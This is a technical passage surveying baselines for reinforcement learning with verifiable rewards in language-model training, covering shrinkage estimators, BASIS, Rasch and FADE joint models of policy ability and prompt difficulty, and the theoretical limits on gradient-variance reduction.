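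Han and colleagues emphasize that shrinkage gives a nonzero advantage when every rollout in a group fails. In the example above, each failure in such a group would get an advantage of −0.14. Shrinkage spreads the expected signal over more groups and makes it less noisy. It does not add to the expected gradient, because the leave-one-out mean already gives the correct gradient on average.

The weight λ is also an estimate. Zeng and colleagues use the variance of the observed group means as the spread, but this variance includes sampling noise. In the example with four rollouts, their formula gives a typical λ of about 0.23 instead of 0.36. This makes only a small difference, reducing the baseline's error by 31% instead of 36%. Yu and colleagues subtract the sampling noise before computing λ.

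### How much does shrinkage help?

Zeng and colleagues compared shrinkage with a leave-one-out mean by measuring both the baseline and the gradient for Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. They used large samples to approximate the true values.

| | 2 rollouts | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the baseline's squared error | 39% | 25% | 13% |
| Reduction in the gradient's squared error | 12.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

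The gradient improves less than the baseline because much of the gradient's noise comes from randomness in the reward, which remains even when the pass rate is known exactly. Zeng and colleagues also report reductions in gradient variance of 11% to 67% during training. Those figures compare separate runs whose policies had diverged, so the measurements on fixed samples are better evidence about the baseline.

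They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the average final accuracy (%).

| Baseline | 2 rollouts | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other prompts | 54.2 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 54.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| Shrinkage | 55.2 | 57.3 | 58.9 |

Shrinkage scored highest in every column, by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The gain with eight rollouts is uncertain, because individual shrinkage runs ranged from 57.9 to 60.1. Gains were larger on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Accuracy rose from 20.3% to 25.7% when the training puzzles had four or five characters, and from 31.1% to 34.3% when they had either two or nine, which gives a wider spread of difficulty. The formula predicts a smaller gain for a wider spread, but an intermediate mixture had the largest gain, at 6.2 points.

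Han and colleagues' results fit the prediction that shrinkage matters less in larger groups. For Qwen3-8B, EBPO's average over five benchmarks was 11.3 points above GRPO's with 8 rollouts, 1.5 above with 16, and 0.5 below with 32. The gap at 8 rollouts is probably inflated, because GRPO scored lower with 8 rollouts than with 4 (54.3 versus 58.7).

The choice of population also matters, because a geometry prompt's difficulty may be closer to the average for geometry than for all of mathematics. Han and colleagues compared training on prompts sorted by topic with training on shuffled prompts. For Qwen3-8B, sorting raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 41.9% to 47.9% but slightly lowered it on AMC 2023, an easier competition. They attribute the gains to a global mean that adapts to the current topic. However, EBPO's global mean weights every reward since the start of training equally, so it adapts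 more slowly as training goes on. It also lags behind an improving policy, unlike a mean over the current batch.

### BASIS: one rollout per prompt

With one rollout per prompt, there are no other rollouts from which to compute p̂, so shrinkage has nothing to combine with the batch mean. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring every prompt's pass rate p₀ under the initial policy before training. It then updates these pass rates in two steps during training.

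First, it raises the log-odds of all prompts by the same amount δ:

log-odds of V = log-odds of p₀ + δ

This formula comes from the policy that maximizes reward under a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. That policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so the odds of passing rise by the same factor on every prompt. The formula is also a Rasch model with fixed difficulties and one changing ability. In training runs with Qwen3-4B, δ rose from about 0.2 to about 2.5 by step 80. A δ of 2.5 raises an initial pass rate of 0.20 to 0.75.

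Second, BASIS compares the predictions with the rewards on the other prompts in the batch. The published weights simplify to

B = V × [ Σ rⱼ / (1 − Vⱼ) ] / [ Σ Vⱼ / (1 − Vⱼ) ]

where the sums run over the other prompts j. If the weighted rewards are 10% higher than predicted, every baseline rises by 10%. Easy prompts have the most influence, because a prompt with a predicted pass rate of 0.9 has nine times the weight of one at 0.1. Like SPO's batch adjustment, this step can push an easy prompt's baseline above 1.

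BASIS chooses δ at each step to make the final baselines fit the batch's rewards as closely as possible. The rollout being evaluated affects this choice, so the gradient is not exactly unbiased. Gong and colleagues point out that taking δ from the preceding batch would fix this. A more avoidable problem is that BASIS uses a baseline of zero for any prompt whose initial rollouts all passed, so a routine pass on that prompt gets an advantage of 1.

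On a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BASIS's baseline had 69% less squared error than a batch mean, and also less than a group mean with eight rollouts. Much of this accuracy comes from the measurements taken before training. Increasing these from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt cut the error by 55% to 59%.

Gong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with three objectives: GRPO, GSPO, and GPG, a simpler policy gradient method. BASIS ran for 150 steps and the other methods for 300, with 512 rollouts per step. The scores are average accuracies (%) on seven mathematics benchmarks.

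| Objective | Group mean, 8 rollouts | Batch mean, 1 rollout | BASIS, 1 rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

BASIS came close to the group mean with half the rollouts during training. But its initial measurements took 64 rollouts on each of 17,398 prompts, about 1.1 million in total, compared with 76,800 in the training run. Gong and colleagues reuse these measurements across many runs, so they add little to each one. For a single run, the few hours of sampling add substantially to the six to eight hours of training. With GSPO, the plain batch mean scored higher than BASIS, though with twice as many training steps.

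BASIS tracks the policy's ability from step to step but keeps prompt difficulties fixed, so it misses uneven progress across subjects. SPO would eventually detect these differences from new results on each prompt, but it cannot use progress on one prompt to update its estimate for another. Gong and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of information but did not test this.

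## How does a joint model of policy ability and prompt difficulty work during training?

A joint model updates its estimates of both the policy's ability and the prompts' difficulties. After each batch, it compares its predicted pass rates with the results and attributes the difference partly to the policy's ability and partly to the difficulties of the prompts in the batch. By contrast, SPO's tracker updates its estimate for each prompt separately, and BASIS raises all its predictions together but never revises a prompt's difficulty.

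### One update of a Rasch model

The simplest version stores one ability θ for the policy and one difficulty b for each prompt. Suppose θ = 0 and b = 1, so the predicted pass rate is σ(−1) = 0.27. The policy then passes four of eight rollouts, although the model expected only 8 × 0.27 = 2.15 passes. The surplus of 1.85 is also the slope of the log-likelihood, upward in θ and downward in b. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

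θ: 0 + 0.1 × 1.85 ≈ 0.18
b: 1 − 0.1 × 1.85 ≈ 0.82

The gap θ − b rises by 0.37, from −1 to −0.63, which raises the prediction to 0.35. The prediction moves only part of the way to the observed rate of 0.50, which is sensible because the rate in a group of eight is noisy.

The new θ raises the prediction for every prompt, while the new b affects only this one. The prediction for a prompt of difficulty 0 that the policy did not attempt rises from 0.50 to 0.55. SPO's tracker would have left it at 0.50.

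In a batch of 256 prompts, the update to the policy's ability θ sums the surpluses from all of them, while the update to each prompt's difficulty b uses only that prompt's surplus. θ therefore needs a much smaller step size to avoid overshooting. Lucky and unlucky results largely cancel in the sum for θ, while a real gain in ability adds up across prompts.

### One policy cannot fix the scale

The change is split evenly between θ and b in this example because their step sizes are equal; the data don't determine the split. Four passes in eight fit θ = 1 and b = 1, which would mean the policy had improved, and fit θ = 0 and b = 0 equally well, which would mean the prompt was easier than estimated. The split doesn't affect the next baseline on this prompt, which depends only on θ − b. It does affect the predictions for all other prompts, which should rise only if the policy has improved.

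Statisticians call this an identification problem. On an ordinary test, many people answer the same items, so fixing a zero point solves it. Xu and colleagues used one model's rating as the zero point. Krsteski and Meyer gave all abilities and difficulties bell-curve priors centred on zero, then set the average ability to zero. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the difficulties sum to zero instead.

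Training has only one test-taker at a time, the current policy. If prompt difficulties can change as well as ability, the zero point of their shared scale can shift at every step without changing any prediction. No number of rollouts can then show whether the policy became stronger or all the prompts became easier for it, so the trainer has to add an assumption.

One option is to anchor the model by fixing the prompt difficulties, as BASIS does, so that all later change counts as a change in ability. *ThinkPrior* (2026) takes its starting difficulties from another model's success rates, then adds the policy's own results.

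An anchor can also come from the model itself. *ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chose fine-tuning examples for a single model. It set each example's difficulty from the model's average loss on the tokens of the reference answer, raised it if the model had answered wrongly despite a low loss, and rescaled the results to a suitable range. It then held the difficulties fixed and found the ability that made the model's right and wrong answers most probable. This gives a unique estimate of ability, but the estimate depends on the chosen range. In a long training run, recomputing the difficulties would also hide progress, because the loss falls as the model improves.

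A prior anchors difficulties more loosely, letting them move away from an initial guess as evidence accumulates. A trainer can also assume that ability and difficulty change at different speeds. The model then attributes a sudden change across many prompts to ability and a lasting peculiarity of one prompt to difficulty.

Some trackers do not separate policy ability from prompt difficulty. In *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) run a separate Kalman filter on each prompt's log-odds of success. Between visits to a prompt, the estimate stays the same but its uncertainty grows in proportion to the size of the policy's weight updates. New results therefore count for more after a long gap or large weight updates. The filter predicts the old pass rate until the next visit, because it has no shared ability estimate that results on other prompts could update.

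### FADE: fast skills and slow difficulties

The most complete joint model for training comes from Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*. The name stands for Factored Ability-Difficulty Estimation, and the method is unrelated to Decugis and colleagues' method of the same name. FADE replaces the single ability with 32 skills:

log-odds of passing prompt i at step t = zᵢ · θₜ − bᵢ

Here zᵢ is a list of 32 numbers for how much the prompt draws on each skill, and θₜ is the policy's current proficiency in each. The dot product multiplies the two lists pairwise and adds the results. The term bᵢ is the difficulty that the skills don't account for.

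FADE computes zᵢ once, before training. A frozen text-embedding model turns each prompt into a vector. Principal component analysis then reduces these vectors to the 32 uncorrelated components that capture the most variation between prompts, and each component is scaled to have the same variance. The skills are therefore statistical features of the text, although some correspond to subjects such as algebra.

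FADE discounts old evidence about the policy's skills faster than old evidence about prompt difficulty. Before each step, it multiplies θ by 0.82 and adds uncertainty, so old evidence about skills fades within a few steps. It updates a prompt's difficulty only when the policy attempts that prompt, and each update keeps 98.5% of the earlier evidence. Duncun and colleagues base this design on a GRPO run on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. In that run, pass rates lost their correlation with earlier values within about 100 steps, but the order of difficulty within a subject stayed correlated for hundreds of steps.

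### How FADE learns from a batch

Exact updating is difficult because, after a pass/fail result, the uncertainty about log-odds no longer follows a bell curve. FADE uses *Pólya–Gamma augmentation*, which introduces an extra variable ω for each prompt. When ω is fixed, the results can be treated as a single measurement of the log-odds with bell-curve noise, so the standard Kalman formulas apply. FADE sets ω to its expected value given the current prediction, so the update is exact for that ω but only approximates the true posterior.

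For a prompt with predicted log-odds μ and k passes in G rollouts, FADE does the following:

1. It computes ω = G tanh(|μ|/2) / (2|μ|).
2. It treats (k − G/2)/ω as a measurement of the log-odds with noise variance 1/ω.
3. It updates all 32 skills from the whole batch at once, adding each difficulty's own uncertainty to the noise.
4. It updates the difficulty of each attempted prompt, given the new skills.

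In the earlier example, μ = −1 and four of eight rollouts pass. This gives ω = 1.85 and a measured log-odds of 0, with a noise variance of 0.54. A new prompt's difficulty starts with a variance of 1. If the rest of the batch leaves the skills unchanged, the difficulty moves 65% of the way toward the measurement, and the predicted pass rate rises from 0.27 to 0.41. If four of eight passed again on the next visit, the difficulty would move only 42% of the remaining way, because its variance is now smaller. The Rasch update with a fixed step size does not adjust for this change in variance.

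The measurement also stays finite when every rollout fails. If the prediction is −1 and no rollout passes, the measurement is −2.2, whereas the log-odds of the group mean would be minus infinity.

When the estimated skills change, so do the predictions for prompts that the policy has not attempted. Suppose the estimate of one skill rises by 0.5 after a batch, and two unattempted prompts each have a predicted pass rate of 0.30. If the first prompt's loading on this skill is 0.8, its log-odds rise by 0.4 and its prediction becomes 0.39. If the second prompt's loading is −0.5, its prediction falls to 0.25. V0 also transfers results to unattempted prompts but uses a large pretrained network, whereas FADE's update takes about half a millisecond.

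*Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) instead uses a graph to share results between prompts. Duncun and colleagues object that smoothing pass rates across neighbouring prompts blurs real differences, for example when one of two similar problems contains a subtle trap. FADE gives each prompt its own difficulty, which preserves that difference once the policy has attempted both problems.

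### Overall progress ends up in the difficulties

The negative loading in this example points to a weakness in the published model. Duncun and colleagues subtract the average embedding before extracting the skills, so each skill's loadings average to zero over all the prompts. The skill terms therefore also average to zero for any value of θ. If the policy improves equally on every prompt, the skills cannot represent that improvement.

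Centring solves the identification problem because it rules out a common shift in θ and b. But it assigns all overall progress to the difficulties, which mixes ability with difficulty, as FADE was meant to prevent. FADE updates difficulties only for attempted prompts, so a prompt last attempted at step 10 keeps a difficulty from that stage of training, while one attempted at step 400 gets a lower value that reflects 400 steps of progress.

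The missing component is probably large, since most of the improvement in Decugis and colleagues' experiment was shared across tasks. Adding a skill on which every prompt has a loading of 1 would restore an overall ability with almost no added complexity, but the trainer would then need an anchor for that ability.

The rapid decay of the skills matters less. A batch of 256 new prompts with eight rollouts each is enough to close about three quarters of the gap between estimated and true skills. If the skills hold steady, their predicted effects would settle at about 77% of their true size, and the difficulties of attempted prompts would account for some of the rest.

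### Results with a matched number of rollouts

FADE's predictions go only to a scheduler, which chooses prompts or decides how many rollouts each one gets. GRPO still uses the group mean as its baseline. Duncun and colleagues tested FADE in five schedulers. One, GVM, gives more rollouts to prompts with pass rates near 0.5 and normally measures those rates with extra rollouts. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks, with the same total number of rollouts for every method.

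| Source of pass rates for GVM | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GVM's own extra rollouts | 42.7 | 12.3 |
| Moving average for each prompt | 43.3 | 12.9 |
| CDAS, a competence–difficulty score | 44.0 | 13.4 |
| FADE | 45.5 | 14.1 |

GRPO without a scheduler scored 37.0 and 12.9. CDAS is the fairest comparison for FADE, because native GVM spends part of its budget on measurement. FADE scored 1.5 points higher than CDAS with Qwen and 0.7 points higher with Llama.

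Across all five schedulers and both models, FADE improved on the native version by 1.3 to 2.9 points, averaged over three random seeds. The standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be chance. Duncun and colleagues give no standard deviations for CDAS. They report gains of 2.1 to 2.8 points for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters with GVM and another scheduler, GRESO.

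The comparison was meant to change only the pass-rate estimates, but the appendix shows that the allocation rule changed too. Native GVM assigns rollouts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). With FADE, it replaces p(1 − p) with the predicted chance of a mixed group plus an uncertainty bonus. The bonus is added to encourage exploration, even though uncertainty would lower the predicted chance itself.

If the policy has never attempted a prompt, the bonus can dominate its score. With a variance of 1, the bonus adds 1.34 at a predicted pass rate of 0.1 but 0.22 at 0.5, so the harder prompt gets the higher score. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy from 45.5 to 44.8, which is still above CDAS.

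This table shows the effect of removing other parts of FADE. The rank correlation measures how well the predictions order prompts by pass rate.

| Version of FADE, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Rank correlation | Accuracy with GVM |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.82 | 45.5 |
| Same memory for skills and difficulties | 0.74 | 43.9 |
| No difficulties | 0.71 | 44.1 |
| No skills | 0.65 | 43.4 |
| Skills with random loadings | 0.66 | 43.5 |

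Random loadings performed about as badly as no skills, so the benefit comes from the text's information about similar problems, not from the 32 extra parameters. Accuracy was 44.2 with 8 skills and 45.1 with 128. The experiments did not include a Rasch model with one shared ability, so they do not show how much the separate skills add to it.

The result for equal memories is hard to explain given how rarely training visits each prompt. The paper gives a budget of 1.44 million rollouts, but its 450 steps of 256 prompts with eight rollouts each total only 0.92 million. Those steps make 115,200 visits to a pool of 150,000 prompts, an average of 0.77 per prompt. On a first visit, lowering a difficulty's memory from 0.985 to 0.90 raises the weight of the new evidence only from 65% to 67%. The change could matter more if the scheduler often returned to a small set of prompts. Otherwise, most of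 the loss must come from the skills' longer memory.

### The reported errors are too large for their definition

Duncun and colleagues also measured prediction error as the mean squared difference from a reference, defined as the pass rate in eight rollouts. One of the methods they tested, an on-policy probe, predicts each pass rate from eight rollouts of its own. Two independent means of eight rollouts have a mean squared difference of

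2p(1 − p)/8 ≤ 0.0625

However, the paper lists the probe's error as 0.073 for Qwen and 0.065 for Llama, and the error exceeds the maximum of 0.0625 in every phase of training. The probe's rank correlation of 0.95 with the reference makes these figures even less plausible. The error can reach 0.0625 only if every pass rate is 0.5, which would leave no real differences to rank. If we treat rank correlation as ordinary correlation, 0.95 implies a mean squared difference of at most about 0.02.

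The figures would make sense if predictions were scored against single rollouts instead of eight-rollout means. An average p(1 − p) of 0.065 would then give the probe an error of 0.073, and it is compatible with a correlation of 0.95.

On this interpretation, FADE's error of 0.118 for Qwen includes 0.065 from the randomness of single rollouts, leaving 0.053 from the prediction itself. A mean of n rollouts has an error of 0.065/n, so FADE's prediction is about as accurate as a mean of 1.2 rollouts on the same prompt. Under the published definition, it is equivalent to at most 2.9 rollouts. FADE is therefore less accurate than a leave-one-out mean in a group of eight, which uses seven rollouts, but a scheduler can't use that mean because it needs an estimate before any rollouts exist.

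The same reference noise affects all the methods, so it does not change their ranking. FADE's error was lower than SPO's (0.127) and CDAS's (0.153). SPO's initial rollouts took 28.4 GPU-hours, while FADE needed 0.06 in total.

### Using the prediction as the baseline

No published training run appears to update abilities and difficulties together and subtract the resulting prediction from the reward. Several methods come close. HA-DW has an anchor that loosely tracks ability, but uses it only to reweight advantages. Zeng and colleagues pull each baseline toward the batch mean, but keep no history for individual prompts. *BV-Blend* (2026) sorts prompts into clusters by their text and blends each group's mean with a running average for its cluster. This running average combines ability and difficulty in one number.

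BASIS comes closest to a joint model of policy ability and prompt difficulty, but it keeps the difficulties fixed. Gong and colleagues found at three checkpoints that rescaling its Rasch predictions to fit the batch's rewards considerably reduced the error. This suggests that a uniform shift in log-odds did not fully describe the policy's progress, although a poorly chosen shift could also explain the result.

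A full version would need only a few changes to ordinary training. At each step, the trainer would do the following:

1. Before sampling, compute and store B = σ(θ − b) for each prompt in the batch.
2. Sample one or more rollouts per prompt and score them.
3. Update the policy using the advantages r − B.
4. Raise θ in proportion to the batch's total surplus of passes, and lower each b in proportion to its own prompt's surplus.
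5. Subtract one constant from θ and every b, chosen to keep the average difficulty of a set of anchor prompts at zero.

In the example with four passes in eight, B is 0.27, so each pass gets an advantage of 0.73 and each failure gets −0.27. With the group mean as the baseline, the advantages would be 0.50 and −0.50. The updated prediction of 0.35 applies only from the next visit to the prompt. Using it immediately would violate Choi and colleagues' condition for an unbiased gradient, because it already depends on the rollouts being evaluated.

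The prediction has to replace the group mean. If a trainer subtracted B first and then let GRPO centre the group as usual, B would cancel:

(r − B) − (group mean − B) = r − group mean

With several rollouts per prompt, the trainer could combine the prediction with the other rewards in the group:

B = (m σ(θ − b) + sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (m + G − 1)

Here m is the number of rollouts the prediction is worth. Zeng and colleagues' method also uses shrinkage, but toward the batch mean instead of a prediction for the individual prompt. If FADE's predictions are worth 1.2 to 2.9 rollouts, they would reduce the baseline's squared error by about 15% to 29% in groups of eight. With one rollout per prompt, the prediction would be the entire baseline.

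A bad prediction can be worse than a batch mean, so the algorithm needs a safeguard. Pan and colleagues switch to an average when the explained variance of their critic is not positive. The same test would work here, preferably computed on earlier batches so that the choice does not depend on the rollouts being evaluated.

### Where the model can fail

A single ability value cannot represent uneven progress across subjects. Duncun and colleagues found that algebra improved steeply over the first 150 steps while geometry lagged behind. FADE can follow these differences when a prompt's text reveals which skills it requires. Duncun and colleagues acknowledge that a short puzzle can require a hard algorithm that its text doesn't reveal, in which case the model has to learn the difficulty from attempts at that puzzle.

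Memorization causes a different error, in which the joint model overestimates pass rates on prompts the policy hasn't trained on. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes how each update reinforces the correct answers sampled for a prompt, which tends to raise that prompt's pass rate. Suppose the log-odds of passing the attempted prompts rise by 1, with 0.6 from general progress and 0.4 from training on those exact prompts. A joint model that attributes the whole rise to ability would predict a pass rate of 0.50 for an unvisited prompt that started at 0.27, but the true rate would be 0.40.

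A trainer could detect this by occasionally testing the policy on prompts that never enter training. Decugis and colleagues saw no sign of it in their experiment, where pass rates rose slightly more on new tasks than on trained ones. The risk is greater when a run repeats its prompts many times. BASIS's main runs went through the training set about 4.4 times.

The order of difficulty can also change, which no Rasch model with fixed difficulties allows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Qwen model before and after training on mathematics and programming, with 1,024 attempts at each of 377 programming problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from 238 to 228. The trained model solved 12 problems that the original never solved, and failed every attempt at 22 that the original had solved.

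Some of these reversals may be due to chance, like the unstable difficulty labels that Chakma and colleagues studied. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1% has a 36% chance of producing no successes in 1,024 attempts. But successes on one problem rose from 0 to 74. The original pass rate was very probably below 0.3%, so the log-odds rose by at least 3.3, far more than a typical gain from this training.

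The training objective can also change difficulties systematically. Dr. GRPO widened the gaps between prompts in Decugis and colleagues' experiment, while Bay and Yearick found in simulation that dividing by the group's spread helped performance on the hardest prompts catch up. A joint model could include this effect by multiplying all difficulties by a factor that changes slowly during training.

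Item response models assume that results on different items are independent once ability and difficulty are known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains how a factor shared by two items breaks this assumption, because success on one then helps predict success on the other even when the test-taker's ability is known. Training sets often contain many problems built from one template, and a policy that learns the template will improve on all of them at once. An item response model that treats these results as separate evidence will understate the uncertainty in its estimate of the policy's overall ability.

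Testing specialists handle such groups of related items, called *testlets*, with an extra term. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses this method for language models that grade several student answers to the same question:

p = σ(θ − b + u)

The term u is the model's particular strength or weakness on a question, and all the model's answers to that question share it. In training, prompts from the same template could share such a term.

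Rollouts on the same prompt are independent given its true pass rate, but an error in the prompt's estimated difficulty affects all of them. FADE accounts for this by adding the difficulty's uncertainty to the measurement noise. With a predicted log-odds of −1 and a difficulty variance of 1, one rollout on each of eight similar prompts provides 2.3 times as much information about the skills as eight rollouts on one prompt. This correction does not cover multi-turn tasks, where attempts may share a partial history. Duncun and colleagues note that these tasks would need a different likelihood.

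## How much cleaner could the gradient get?

Even a perfect estimate of the pass rate leaves noise in the gradient, because the reward itself is random. This limits how much any item response model can improve on a group mean, and the limit depends on the group size.

### The ceiling for each group size

With the true pass rate as baseline, a rollout's advantage is r − p, which has a variance of p(1 − p). A leave-one-out mean averages the other G − 1 rewards, so it adds its own variance of p(1 − p)/(G − 1). The rollout's reward is independent of that mean, so the two variances add up:

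Var(advantage) = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/(G − 1) = p(1 − p) · G/(G − 1)

Switching to the true pass rate therefore removes a share of 1/G, whatever the value of p.

| Rollouts per prompt | Variance with leave-one-out mean, as a multiple of p(1 − p) | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 8 | 1.14 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 1.07 | 6.25% |
| 64 | 1.02 | 1.6% |

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) derives the same dependence for a prompt's whole gradient under RLOO. The variance is proportional to p(1 − p)/(G − 1), which is the formula above divided by G, the number of rollouts averaged. The paper assumes that rewards are uncorrelated with gradient sizes, and it analyses only the length of each gradient, not its direction.

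The full gradient also contains cross terms, because each rollout's reward enters the baselines of the others in its group. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* includes these terms and gives an exact version of the three-part error formula for N rollouts:

(uG + v + w/(G − 1)) / N

Here u reflects differences between prompts, v is the noise that remains when the true pass rate is the baseline, and w is the noise from the group mean. A perfect baseline removes only the last term. If w equals v, that term is exactly 1/G of the noise within prompts. The paper's estimates of w/v on five training tasks lie between 0.91 and 1.01, so the 1/G ceiling also holds approximately for the full gradient. Differences between prompts make the percentage reduction in total error somewhat smaller.

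### When does a prediction beat the group mean?

Suppose a baseline misses the pass rate by e, and the error is independent of the new rollout. The mean squared advantage is then

p(1 − p) + e²

For a leave-one-out mean, e² averages p(1 − p)/(G − 1). A prediction is better if its typical error is below the square root of this value. At a pass rate of 0.5, that threshold is 0.50 with two rollouts, 0.29 with four, 0.19 with eight and 0.13 with 16. To be more accurate than the leave-one-out mean with eight rollouts, an item response model's prediction for such a prompt would have to be within about 0.8 log-odds of the true value.

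Predictions from the prompt alone can miss this target. In a test by Choi and colleagues, predictions from the policy's activations on the prompt differed from eight-rollout pass rates by 0.234 on average. The mean of seven fresh rollouts would differ from those pass rates by at most about 0.21 on average. An item response model could do better by also using the prompt's earlier results.

Combining the prediction with the group is safer than choosing between them. If the prediction is as accurate as a mean of m rollouts, the best mixture has a squared error of

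p(1 − p) / (m + G − 1)

which is lower than the error of either part. The table uses m = 2.9, the most favourable estimate of the accuracy of FADE's predictions.

| Rollouts per prompt | Change in variance, prediction alone | Change in variance, combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −33% | −37% |
| 4 | +1% | −12% |
| 8 | +18% | −4% |
| 16 | +26% | −1% |

The trainer does not need the exact value of m, the number of rollouts the prediction is worth. The combination still beats the leave-one-out mean if the trainer overestimates m by up to a factor of two.

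### More prompts for the same budget

A good prediction could save more by making groups unnecessary, which would free rollouts for other prompts. Choi and colleagues prove that, for a baseline of fixed quality, gradient variance is lowest with one rollout per prompt.

One experiment trained OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO using fixed pass rates, measured in advance, as baselines. At all 20 training steps, gradient variance, estimated from the optimizer's running averages, was higher with eight rollouts per prompt than with one. The gap was wider for a mixture of subjects than for mathematics alone.

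The size of the gain follows from the ratios in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. The table compares a perfect baseline with a leave-one-out mean in groups of eight, for the same total number of rollouts.

| Training task | Reduction in gradient error, still in groups of eight | Reduction with one rollout per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 6% | 48% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 10% | 28% |
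| Prime factorisation | 10% | 22% |
| GSM8K | 11% | 13% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 12% | 13% |

On the two standard mathematics collections, the extra prompts barely help, because gradients differ little between prompts compared with the noise within each prompt. They help much more on the three synthetic tasks. The underlying ratios cover only the last four of the model's 28 blocks and come from one point in training, so they may not describe a whole run.

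A real baseline would also have to be accurate, because with one rollout per prompt there is no group to correct the prediction. On GSM8K, the prediction would need to be worth about six rollouts to match groups of eight. At m = 2.9, the gradient would be about 14% noisier than with groups of eight, whereas on base conversion it would be about 34% less noisy. SPO's stored counts could pass the GSM8K threshold, but only after many visits to prompts whose pass rates change slowly.

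*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that a new prompt can also take more compute than another rollout on an old one, because the model has to process each new prompt once, while further rollouts reuse the stored result. In its analysis, the best number of rollouts per prompt grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio of the compute for reading a prompt to the compute for generating a response, so doubling this ratio raises the best number by 59%. This matters for short answers about long documents, but hardly for long solutions to short mathematics problems.

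### Long agent tasks

Sampling groups takes the most compute when the policy acts as an agent over many turns. *PEARL* (2026) reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the running time in an experiment with Qwen3-8B on software issues, even with four times as many GPUs for rollouts as for training. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) allows each attempt at a software task up to 300 turns and an hour. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that complex or live environments often provide only one attempt per prompt, which rules out groups.

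In these settings, an item response model would be an alternative to a batch mean or a critic instead of a group mean. The critic has an advantage because the ceiling applies only to baselines that give one value per prompt. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that in multi-turn conversations, the variance of GRPO with large groups equals that of PPO with an accurate critic plus a term for the changes in expected reward that the group mean misses. A Rasch prediction misses the same changes, as in the earlier example of good and poor plans.

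### Groups in which every rollout fails

With a stored or predicted baseline B, a group in which no response passes still changes the policy, which can seem to let it learn from prompts that are currently too hard.

On a prompt that the policy never solves, this adds no signal on average. All rewards are zero, and the expected update is

−B · E[∇log π(y | x)] = 0

Each update makes the sampled failures less likely and other responses more likely, but those other responses are failures too. The changes cancel on average, so the update only adds noise, which grows with B². The correct baseline for a prompt the model always fails is zero, which would leave the policy unchanged.

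If the policy occasionally solves the prompt, all-fail groups do carry some information. With a pass rate of 0.02, 85% of groups of eight contain no pass. With the true pass rate as baseline, these groups supply only 1.7% of the prompt's expected gradient. A baseline of 0.2 would raise their share to 17%, but passes would contribute less, so the expected gradient would stay the same. The mean squared advantage would rise from 0.020 to 0.052. An item response model is useful here mainly if it correctly estimates that the pass rate is close to zero.

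### The pass rate is not quite the best baseline

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the expected reward the variance-minimizing baseline. This is a common simplification. The exact minimum is Greensmith and colleagues' mean of rewards weighted by squared gradient size, which is also equal to

B\* = p + Cov(r, |∇log π|²) / E[|∇log π|²]

An item response model estimates p but not the second term, so even a perfect model would miss B\* whenever passes and failures tend to have gradients of different sizes.

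*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the weighted mean to individual tokens. At token t, each response's reward is weighted by W, the sum of the response's squared gradient sizes up to that token. If a group contains one pass with W = 10 and one failure with W = 30, the baseline is 10/40 = 0.25 instead of the unweighted mean of 0.5.

Measuring W directly would require a separate gradient calculation for every token. The method instead estimates each token's squared gradient size from the model's output probabilities:

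1 − 2π(chosen token) + Σ π(token)²

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the estimate is 0.0002 when the policy chooses the likely token and 1.96 when it chooses the unlikely one. Responses with many unlikely choices therefore have the most influence on the baseline.

Hao and colleagues assume that squared gradient size grows with response length, but Li and colleagues found that longer responses sometimes had smaller squared gradients than shorter ones in the same group. Li and colleagues measured this with their own approximation, however, and their derivation assumes that gradients at different tokens point in similar directions, whereas Hao and colleagues assume that they are roughly orthogonal.

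Li and colleagues compared the baselines on AIME 2025. The scores are the highest accuracies (%) during training.

| Baseline | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B with Python |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| GRPO | 25.3 | 18.5 |
| Weighted by length | 27.3 | 20.8 |
| Weighted by gradient, whole response | 30.1 | 21.2 |
| Weighted by gradient, each token | 30.3 | 28.1 |

The token-level version also performed about as well with four rollouts per prompt as with 32, which cut the number of generated tokens by about two thirds. Several of the other runs collapsed partway through training, so much of the benefit may have come from avoiding collapse.

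### Measurements of gradient noise

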